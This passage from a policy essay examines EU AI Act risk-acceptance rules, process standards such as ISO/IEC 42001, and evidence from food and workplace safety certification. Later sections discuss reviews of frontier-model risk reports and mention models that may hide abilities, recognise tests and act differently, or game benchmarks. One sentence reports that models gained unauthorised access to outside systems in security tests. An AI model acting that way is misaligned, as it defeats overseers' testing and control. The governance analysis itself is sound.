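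EU medical device law now defines reducing risk "as far as possible" to mean reducing it as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The AI proposal used the phrase without the definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard. The duty needs a limit, and they expected that limit to be the "state of the art", a term so vaguely defined as to be almost circular. If it means industry practice, large companies can shift it for commercial reasons. They gave the example of Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it accepted to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

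They preferred a test of reasonableness, as in negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and the usefulness it would destroy. For example, no country wants a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, even though it would save lives. They conceded that the strict wording has some value as a signal to companies tempted to save money on safety. They also wanted the balance tilted towards caution, because people can disagree about how much each factor counts and a provider has an interest in resolving doubts in the way that costs it least.

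The final Act falls awkwardly between the two positions. Legislators took "as far as technically feasible" from the European Parliament's draft, but left out its requirement that providers "reasonably" judge risks acceptable and its instruction to weigh risk measures against the system's benefits. They also kept a provision from the Council's draft that limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

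Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads the final article as a reasonableness test, under which providers may stop reducing risk when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. That is a sensible way to run a risk programme, but it is not obviously what "technically feasible" means, since a safeguard can be feasible and still ruinously expensive. The reading has to rely on the Act's general aim of proportionality. The rules for high-risk systems do not start to apply until December 2027, so the courts probably won't settle the question for some years.

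### Criteria that someone else sets

Teichmann's reading matches a long-established principle in safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires a company to adopt every safeguard unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a provider could add a second model that double-checks each X-ray and cuts serious harms from 3 to 1 per 100,000 X-rays. At €1 per X-ray, this costs €50,000 for each serious harm avoided, and the provider would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate. At €500 per X-ray, it costs €25 million for each harm avoided, and the provider could probably refuse. If "as far as possible" were taken literally, the provider would have to add the second model at either price.

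British regulators combine ALARP with numerical limits. Guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies between those limits. A patient who has one chest X-ray a year would fall in that range even if all 3 serious harms per 100,000 were deaths. Regulators would then judge both of the example's providers on whether they had left out any reasonable safeguard.

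French railways have used another principle, that a new system must be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. Whether the X-ray software passes depends on what it is compared with. If hospitals currently read images in order of arrival and a tenth of the 1,000 urgent patients come to serious harm, existing practice causes 100 harms per 100,000 X-rays. Software that reduces this to 3 harms easily passes, leaving aside the delays from false alarms, and Provider B's strict limit would keep a very useful product out of hospitals. Compared with a rival product that misses only 1% of urgent images and so causes 1 harm, the same software fails.

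EU railway rules go further and give figures for technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure will occur at most once in a billion operating hours. For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the figure is once in 10 million hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, from 1986, start from everyday danger. Someone living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. (Automated driving rules and proposals for frontier models also contain limits on rates of harm.)

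These figures are easier to state than to verify. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which is too long to test directly, so railway engineers calculate the failure rate from the reliability of components and how the system combines them. The X-ray software has no component with a known failure rate for unusual images, so its provider would have to rely on test results and assumptions about patients. A fixed limit would therefore stop A from choosing the criterion but still leave it discretion in making the estimate.

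### Knowledge of the risk and authority to accept it

There is a strong case for letting providers make that estimate. The X-ray company knows which hospitals supplied its training images, which cases the software tends to get wrong and what another round of training would cost. A regulator would need months to learn as much about one product, and it would have many to assess. An outsider without this knowledge might also set a limit that no product could meet.

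But knowing the size of a risk doesn't entitle a company to decide that other people should bear it. The patient who waits gains nothing from the company's savings. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the Commission itself has called the choice of an acceptable risk level for society an "eminently political responsibility". Provider A is deciding whether its own system's risk is acceptable, and its competitors put pressure on it to be lenient.

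Giving the decision to a standards committee would only partly answer this objection. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that committees drawn mostly from the technology industry have the legitimacy, or the expertise in human rights, to set such limits. They propose that regulators issue guidance on acceptable risk and that affected groups have a say in it. The Parliament's draft would have involved experts and outside stakeholders in reducing risks "when relevant", but the final Article 9 leaves that out.

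Providers could estimate the risk and disclose their methods, while a public authority sets the limit for each use after hearing from patients, hospitals and manufacturers. This division seems workable for X-ray software, where people broadly agree on what counts as serious harm.

### Rates of rights violations

It works much less well for fundamental rights, which Article 9 and prEN 18228 both cover. Suppose software that screens job applicants rejects 1 in 10,000 because of their ethnicity. The provider could hardly defend this by citing a criterion that allows 1 in 5,000, since the law prohibits discrimination against each of those applicants. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numeric thresholds for such harms and leaves standards bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time.

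Rights also differ in how far the law lets anyone limit them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows no exception to the ban on torture. It permits limits on privacy if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. An unjustified interference with privacy is unlawful even if it rarely happens. The draft standard has an annex on these differences and on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with rights, but the annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance and adds no requirements. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a questionnaire for the separate rights assessment that certain deployers of high-risk systems must prepare.

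Numbers can still help to detect a violation. US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer selects 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 75%, and the employer has to explain itself. The four-fifths ratio is a trigger threshold for scrutiny, and an employer with a ratio of 85% is still not allowed to discriminate even slightly.

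Averages can also hide differences in risk between groups. Suppose half the patients in the X-ray example are women, and all 3 serious harms per 100,000 uses happen to women. The risk is then 6 per 100,000 uses for women and zero for men. Provider A's limit of 10 per 100,000 would still allow the release, unless A has also set a criterion for differences between groups.

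## What is the case for process requirements in a fast-moving field?

The main academic defence of process requirements comes from Coglianese and Lazer, who argue that they have an advantage over other rules when the regulated organisations differ greatly and the results society cares about are hard to measure. Supporters of process requirements for AI say the field meets both conditions.

### The two conditions

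The case for process requirements starts from the cost of studying and inspecting firms. If regulators could do this for free, any kind of rule would work, because they could write a separate design requirement for each firm and revise it whenever the technology changed. But regulators have limited staff, and a firm can usually work out more cheaply than they can how its own operations cause harm. The firm, however, has little reason to spend money on protecting other people or to share what it knows.

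A performance requirement uses the firm's knowledge, but the regulator must be able to measure the result at a reasonable cost. A design requirement avoids the measurement problem, but one design suits every firm only if firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable. The table shows which kind of rule this reasoning supports in each situation.

| | Results cheap to measure | Results costly to measure |
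|---|---|---|
| Firms alike, technology stable | Performance or design requirements | Design requirements |
| Firms varied or technology changing | Performance requirements | Process requirements |

Change over time counts as variation, so the speed of AI development matters here as well as its diversity. A rule that names a technique goes out of date when developers drop the technique, whereas a duty to look for hazards still applies to the next system. (Numerical limits can go out of date too.)

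Coglianese and Lazer put process requirements in the bottom-right cell partly by elimination, as a strategy to use, "if nowhere else", where the other kinds are not feasible. Showing that process requirements reduce harm there would still require evidence.

### Does AI meet them?

Two decades later, Coglianese applied the argument to AI with Colton Crum, a computer science researcher. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, they compare fixed rules to roadside barriers, which work only if someone knows in advance where the road goes. They compare process requirements to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as a person holds the other end.

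The first premise in the case for process requirements is that AI systems vary widely in their design, training, use and potential harms. A skin cancer detector has little in common with a film recommender, and a public repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists over 1,000 AI risks. The premise is convincing for AI as a whole, but much less so for a single use such as sorting X-rays, where the same test images would work for every product.

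The second premise matters more, because performance requirements work well for varied firms as long as someone can measure the result. Coglianese and Crum argue that the harmful outputs of AI are often too numerous or too hard to define, or are practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They accept exceptions, such as an AI-assisted braking system in a car, which could undergo the same test as any other braking system. The X-ray software seems to be another exception.

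Another difficulty, separate from measurement, is deciding how much safety to require. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese doubts that regulators can turn a principle such as safety into a performance requirement, and asks, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" A process requirement leaves that question to the provider.

The argument is stronger for general-purpose models. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares them to a Swiss army knife because they have many uses. Suppose a restaurant uses such a model to take orders, and a regulator sets a minimum accuracy for those orders. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and the accuracy test would not have covered it. Performance requirements cover only the problems that someone has specified in advance. A process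 requirement would make the developer watch how people use its model and respond as new uses appear.

That is a good reason not to rely on performance tests alone for a general-purpose model, but they are still useful. Coglianese and Crum accept that performance tests may suit a product that uses such a model for one narrow task, such as checking legal citations. Developers can't foresee every use either, and the company behind the restaurant's model may never hear about the allergen questions. An incomplete set of tests would still catch some failures that a developer's own process had missed. The two kinds of requirement can also be combined. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator might add a fixed rule for a well-understood risk, such as one specifying how a chatbot must respond when someone asks how to harm themselves.

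### Evidence from food, chemicals and pollution

Food processing fits both conditions well. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and one part of a batch can be contaminated when another is clean. Plants also differ widely. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even among makers of fruit juice, no two use the same source of ingredients or the same technique.

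After the US government introduced hazard analysis (HACCP) in meat and poultry plants, it found *Salmonella* about 10% to 60% less often, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven food-borne bacteria that health authorities track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who collected these figures, warn that they are before-and-after comparisons with no control for other causes. For example, the Department of Agriculture combined HACCP with performance standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Plants had to write plans and also have their meat tested, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the plans.

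The evidence on chemical safety is weaker. The US rules on process safety management cover more than 25,000 facilities, and both industry and unions have supported them. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the rules date from 1992, halfway through that period.

Massachusetts reported that its firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999, under a law that requires them to write reduction plans but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87%, more than the national average. But emissions also fell by more than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable planning law.

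Later research is more favourable. Coglianese and Crum cite one study that found lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and another that found fewer food-borne illnesses after HACCP was introduced. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese calls the long-term evidence "less clear" and warns that firms may take their duties seriously at first and later treat them as routine paperwork. The early *Salmonella* figures don't show whether the gains lasted, because they end about four years after the first plants adopted HACCP.

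### Plans that nobody follows

Critics object that a firm can write a plan and ignore it, or write a poor one, and the early years of HACCP supported them. The FDA inspected fish processors once a year and looked at only one product line. In about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply with it.

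Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time. These inspectors could see whether workers followed a plant's safety plan, but most lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and still found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 cases the hazard analysis was incomplete. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

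Coglianese and Lazer reply that firms break every kind of rule, so the test is whether a requirement reduces harm. They concede, though, that the conditions that rule out other requirements also make it hard for a regulator to say what good management is. If nobody can specify the right design or measure the result, an inspector has little to compare a plan with. Regulators can publish detailed guidance, approve plans in advance (as Canada does for fish processing), or send in outside auditors. But detailed guidance reduces the flexibility that justified the process requirement, advance approval takes staff, and auditors paid by the firm have a reason to be lenient.

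How much inspection a scheme needs depends on what firms stand to gain from planning. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change that saves it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. But there may also be a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on. In that case the expected result is a loss of $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

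An AI provider that must withdraw a model whenever it finds a dangerous flaw has a similar incentive, because it can avoid the expense by testing less. A process requirement therefore has to cover both the search for hazards and the response to them, and someone has to check that the search was thorough. The Massachusetts law doesn't require a response, on the theory that many of the changes firms discover will pay for themselves. That theory wouldn't hold for meat plants, because customers can rarely trace an illness to one plant, so a plant doesn't bear the full cost of its mistakes.

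A Danish survey offers some evidence that certified safety management systems are more than paperwork. Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) compared 4,202 workplaces with and without certified systems. The certified workplaces reported more systematic procedures, as expected, but also more practical safety work. However, the data are self-reported, and certified workplaces may be more inclined to describe themselves as active.

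### Injuries at certified workplaces

Injury records are better evidence, and researchers have used them to study OHSAS 18001, a management system standard closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. OHSAS 18001 covered health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it. It set no maximum injury rate, so a dangerous factory could hold a certificate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data that American workplaces had reported to the government. Martin Cottam, who chaired the ISO committee on health and safety at work, described an earlier version of the study in *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, a podcast from the certification company LRQA. Ten certifiers supplied the names and addresses of every American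 workplace they had certified, just over 1,300. The injury data came from a survey of nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, which private employers must answer by law. The analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. This is fewer than the 1,300 that the certifiers listed, probably because the survey samples only some workplaces each year.

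Safer firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would bias a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces. The researchers therefore paired each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. Suppose injuries fell from 10 to 6 a year at certified workplaces and from 10 to 7.5 at their matches. The researchers would credit certification with a 20% reduction, from 7.5 to 6, and attribute the rest of the fall to whatever affected both groups.

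The study also found a 20% reduction in all injuries and illnesses, and a 24% reduction in cases where a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties. The earlier version also found 19% fewer cases involving time off work, but its estimate for the most severe cases was imprecise.

The study also confirmed that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years, and each additional case with lost working time with 36% lower odds. This effect is separate from the 20%, because the method compares changes over time. A buyer can therefore expect a certified supplier to be safer both because safer workplaces are more likely to seek certification and because the standard itself improves safety.

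Matching can't remove every alternative explanation. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace old machines, and the new machines might account for most of the improvement. Certification can also change how carefully a company records injuries. In *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury*, Ghahramani and Summala (2017) raised the possibility that some Iranian companies had deliberately left injuries unrecorded, especially after they were certified.

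The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) followed 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems and 12,297 that did not. The adopters had 14% fewer severe accidents than the others two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it. If certification had produced a further 20% fall, the gap would have grown to about 31%, which is outside the study's margin of error. The study also found no decrease in accidents of all severities.

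Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that safer workplaces may be the ones that choose certification, or that workplaces may improve while preparing for their first audit. The second explanation would support process requirements, because the standard would have improved safety before certification. The data can't distinguish between the two. Denmark has also exempted certified workplaces from official inspections, so certification there may have replaced pressure from inspectors with pressure from auditors.

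In Spain, firms in dangerous industries seem to have been keener to get certified. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 firms. Certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, at 54 per 1,000 employees against 62, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their rate of fatal accidents was about 13 times as high, which was statistically significant. The survey covered a single period, and certificates were more common in sectors with more accidents, so the figures are weak evidence of how certification affects a given firm.

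The smaller studies had mixed results. Ghahramani and Summala compared three certified Iranian companies with three uncertified ones and found no overall effect. One certified company's average injury rate fell from about 16 per 100 employees a year to 5, but the fall had begun before it was certified. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, reviewed the research on such systems in general and found 13 studies of adequate quality, only one of which was high quality. Most results were positive and none were negative, but the reviewers considered the evidence too weak to recommend for or against the systems.

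The American and Danish studies are good evidence that certified workplaces are safer on average, at least in those two countries, but their findings differ on whether certification makes workplaces safer. The American result is encouraging, but a large Danish study contradicts it, so a committee writing an AI standard shouldn't assume a 20% benefit.

### What carries over to AI

Even a committee that trusts the American result would not know which clauses to copy. Cottam pointed out in the LRQA podcast that the study doesn't show how the standard changed the way people worked. Several studies in a review by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found significantly fewer accidents in organisations with certified safety management systems, but they did not agree on which parts of the systems helped most.

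Certification can also shift a firm's attention towards whatever an auditor can check. Hohnen and Hasle, in *Making work environment auditable*, studied certified safety management in Denmark and found that systems that met the standard were still weak at handling complex problems in the working environment, and that certification had changed which topics the systems dealt with. An AI provider might likewise keep excellent records of its training data while neglecting a risk that is harder to document, such as doctors gradually trusting the X-ray software too much.

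Factories and AI differ most in what researchers can count. A small workplace that averages three injuries a year may record one or six through luck alone, so a yearly limit on injuries would be a poor test of it. That makes process requirements for workplace safety easy to justify. Researchers can still evaluate those requirements, because the luck averages out across hundreds of workplaces.

Some uses of AI are similar. If enough makers of medical or hiring software obtained certificates, and hospitals and employers recorded errors in the same way, researchers could repeat the American study, counting wrong decisions instead of injuries. They could then find out whether a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 improves products or mainly attracts companies that were already careful.

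Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of test. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs roughly 350 events in one group and 280 in the other to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall. Factories have that many injuries quickly. But if six AI companies each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be one about every 17 years on average. That rarity fully meets the second condition for process requirements, that results are hard to measure, but it also means nobody could use the record of catastrophes to check whether the requirements worked.

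Major chemical accidents are the closest parallel among the older examples, and the evidence for process requirements is thin there too. Chemical companies can treat small leaks as a warning, assuming that leaks and explosions share some causes, and AI developers can track minor failures in the same way. But a process that reduces minor failures lowers the risk of a catastrophe only if the two share causes, and factory injury statistics can't show whether they do.

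## Can conformity with a process standard show that a highly capable model is safe?

Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Nobody can judge process standards for these models by counting catastrophes. A customer or regulator who learns that a developer conforms to such a standard has to draw conclusions about the model from facts about the company. Critics of this inference often fail to distinguish three claims: that conformity is not sufficient for safety, that it is no evidence of safety, and that it does harm by giving false assurance.

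### Insufficient, uninformative or harmful

Conformity with a process standard is not sufficient to show that a model is safe. The developer chooses its own limits, so it could choose bad ones, meet every clause, and still have a dangerous model. Supporters of process requirements accept this. Coglianese and Lazer, for example, concede that an inspector may have little to compare a firm's plan with.

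The much stronger claim that conformity is no evidence of safety is true only if developers with dangerous models are just as likely to conform as developers with safe ones. Suppose half of all developers have safe models. If 90% of them and 60% of the rest conform, a conforming developer has a 60% chance of having a safe model, up from 50%. If 90% of both groups conform, the chance stays at 50%.

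One certified company's failure does not prove that certificates are worthless, because a certificate can be evidence of safety without guaranteeing it. Certified American and Danish factories had fewer injuries or severe accidents on average than uncertified ones. There are too few frontier AI developers for a similar study, and if they all held the same certificate, it would be useless for telling them apart.

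False assurance makes a process standard harmful overall only if people mistake a certificate for a finding about the model, and the harm from their taking less care exceeds the harm the process prevents. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power warned more generally that audits can reassure people while telling them little. Denmark exempts certified workplaces from official inspections, which could cause this kind of harm, though the Danish accident data show no sign of it. Nobody has measured how customers of frontier developers react to certificates.

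### Five steps from the company to the model

Getting from "the developer follows the process" to "the model is safe" takes five steps.

| Step | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer follows the process for this model | The certificate covers a different product, or the auditor overlooks a lapse |
| Hazards | The developer has listed every hazard that matters | Nobody thought of one |
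| Evaluation | The tests measure those hazards | A test measures something easier |
| Criteria | A model within the developer's limits is safe enough | The developer set the limits too loosely |
| Use | The model behaves in use as it did in the tests | A new version, tool or setting changes its behaviour |

If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. If a step fails, the model may still be safe, but conformity with the process is no longer a good reason to think so.

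An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate states which of a company's activities it covers. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several companies. That certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock, but doesn't show that the other companies trained their models safely. Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025 for its AI management system, and Microsoft obtained one that year for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Companies can change the scope later, so a customer needs to read the current certificate.

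General risk standards describe how to look for hazards, whereas frontier developers mostly start from a fixed list. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the two approaches. It examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are the companies' own policies for testing for dangerous abilities and responding to them. It compares these with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards, but largely leaves out ISO/IEC 42001. The frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they tend not to mention the limits of the developer's own knowledge, although the standards require this.

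A fixed list directs attention to severe hazards, but a developer can work through all of it and still miss a hazard that isn't on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, because what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and systems they connect to it.

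**Evaluation.** Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help criminals break into computer networks, and finds that it solves 40% of the practice hacking exercises. That figure doesn't show how many real attacks the model would make possible or how much damage they would do. In the Oxford comparison, Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks rely heavily on such evaluations but leave unclear how the results translate into likelihood and severity. It is also often unclear how a developer combines the results of several methods. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern that the evaluation group METR (2026) raised in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models.

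Developers' safety frameworks tend to give little explicit justification for their thresholds. Anthropic, which was among the most open about its reasoning, loosely modelled its safety levels on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials. But it is unclear whether a given level represents the same amount of risk in biology as in hacking, so a developer could meet all of its own criteria and still be far stricter about one hazard than another.

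Medical device makers face a similar problem when they reuse the risk analysis of an older product. ISO 14971 permits this only if they systematically evaluate how the differences between the two devices could affect hazardous situations. Meta and Anthropic also compare a new model with other models to decide how much testing it needs, but the Oxford researchers could not tell whether developers examine the differences in the same way. The setting can change as well as the model. During security tests in 2026, models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of these incidents, though none of them is evidence for or against certification.

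A better standard could fix some of these steps more easily than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts the difficulties into three groups: a lack of scientific consensus, conflicts between frontier practice and established risk management, and failures to apply what people already agree on. A committee could address the third group fairly quickly, for instance by requiring developers to list foreseeable misuses. It could resolve some of the conflicts by choosing a single definition of risk, but it can't supply the research needed for scientific consensus.

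### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic's reports on its own models offer a more detailed example of how a documented process relates to a conclusion about safety. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose, and published it with one internal and one outside review.

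Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses catastrophic risks, including those from misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims. Among other things, Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere without the company having noticed. It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular contexts, and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

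This is much more specific than the records an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would expect. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. Anthropic might be underestimating the models' hidden abilities or how often they recognise tests, and the models' behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models lacked the capability to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training had aligned them or safeguards would have stopped them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public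 version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If Anthropic trained a much more capable successor, followed the same process and got the same results on its alignment tests, its records would look as good as before, but METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low would no longer apply.

Anthropic also draws on several kinds of evidence that misalignment has not gone unnoticed, including its experience with earlier models and a dedicated alignment assessment. Together, these are stronger evidence if the methods fail independently. If two checks each miss a problem 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they share a weakness, such as failing when a model recognises that it is being tested, both could miss the problem up to 20% of the time.

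The case is limited evidence about standards, because METR assessed a report that Anthropic wrote under its own policy and did not audit the company against ISO/IEC 42001. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review strongly supports the claim that conformity is not sufficient to show safety, because the reviewers remained unconvinced on the central point despite an elaborate process. The process was still informative, since the withheld examples changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR would not have seen them if Anthropic had written nothing down.

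An earlier METR review had a similar outcome. Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. An auditor who checked only that the company had run a survey and recorded the results might have found nothing wrong.

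### Requiring a safety case and an outside review

Supporters of process requirements can reply that these are faults of a weak process. A standard could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It could also require an outside body to review the argument. The developer in the hacking example would then have to explain why a score of 40% on practice exercises means the model is safe to release, and the reviewer could dispute each step of the explanation.

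This reply is the strongest because a safety case requires the developer to defend the steps between its process and its model. Anthropic's report already resembles one. But the reply mostly describes what standards could require, not what they require now. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often provide for outside experts or testing, while risk standards rarely include outside testing. Some frameworks also provide for early tests that trigger a deeper assessment, which general risk standards rarely do. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is a long time in this field.

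A duty to produce a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft type already had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that BAE Systems, which had prepared the case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, which supports requiring good safety cases.

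Outside reviewers need access to the evidence, and the public needs some way to judge the reviewers. METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, later examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A developer has reasons to avoid making that kind of judgement about itself.

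Readers have to take much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions on trust, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate worry.

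METR published its review of the misalignment section in October, but the review covered risk as of July. In its June progress report, METR (2026) considered periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessing a single model at release. Periodic reviews would cover models that a company uses internally before releasing them, but a company could develop a dangerous model between reviews, so a standard would need some trigger for an extra review. It would also have to specify what happens if the reviewer finds the safety case inadequate. A developer that only has to publish the review and respond to it can release the model anyway and still conform.

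### Failures of organisation

Another reply is that organisational failures cause many accidents, and a process standard addresses those failures. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the wing. During the flight, engineers had wanted photographs of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, a failure that better test equipment would not have fixed.

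AI developers have similar lapses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report for security specialists, mentions that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk, though no higher than "low". Someone with a duty to check each safeguard every month might have found the gap much sooner.

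The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that conformity is no evidence of safety. If careless organisation causes some accidents, and a standard makes organisations less careless, then conformity should be some evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of AI accidents would have organisational causes, which nobody knows yet, and on whether companies follow the process in practice. In American meat plants, a poor plan could stay in use for a long time despite daily inspection.

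This does little to rebut the claim that conformity is not enough to show that a model is safe. A company can have clear responsibilities, honest managers and generous safety budgets, and still not know how to find out whether a model hides its abilities. The space shuttle Columbia's engineers, by contrast, knew they wanted photographs of the area where foam had struck the shuttle.

### No test can establish safety either

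Critics of process standards often want tests of the model instead, but a natural reply is that no available test can show that a highly capable model is safe. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI, though her essay gives her own views. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught their models to do well on them.

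Statistics also limit what even a perfectly honest test can show. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in trials of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. A model that performed 10 million such tasks a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. The bound also would not apply to kinds of tasks that the trials did not include.

For loss of control, a committee can't show that a model is safe simply by replacing a process requirement with a pass threshold. But the lack of a conclusive test doesn't make conformity with a process standard any more conclusive. This argument also applies much less to narrow hazards, such as whether a model will explain how to make a known poison.

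Tests can also show that a model is dangerous, an advantage the reply leaves out. If the model in the hacking example breaks into a well-defended test network, the developer learns something important, even if it would have learned little from a failed attempt. An audit of the developer's files would rarely reveal this unless the files contained test results. METR also based its agreement that the risk was low mainly on what the models could do, which is easier to test than what they would choose to do.

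Cotra instead concludes from the weakness of tests that the current talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She supports shared technical standards and thinks companies worldwide will probably need to follow them, but she first wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could judge both the companies and their evaluators. A standard could require such publication even before anyone agrees on what result is good enough.

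## Can a standard fix how performance is measured without setting a pass threshold?

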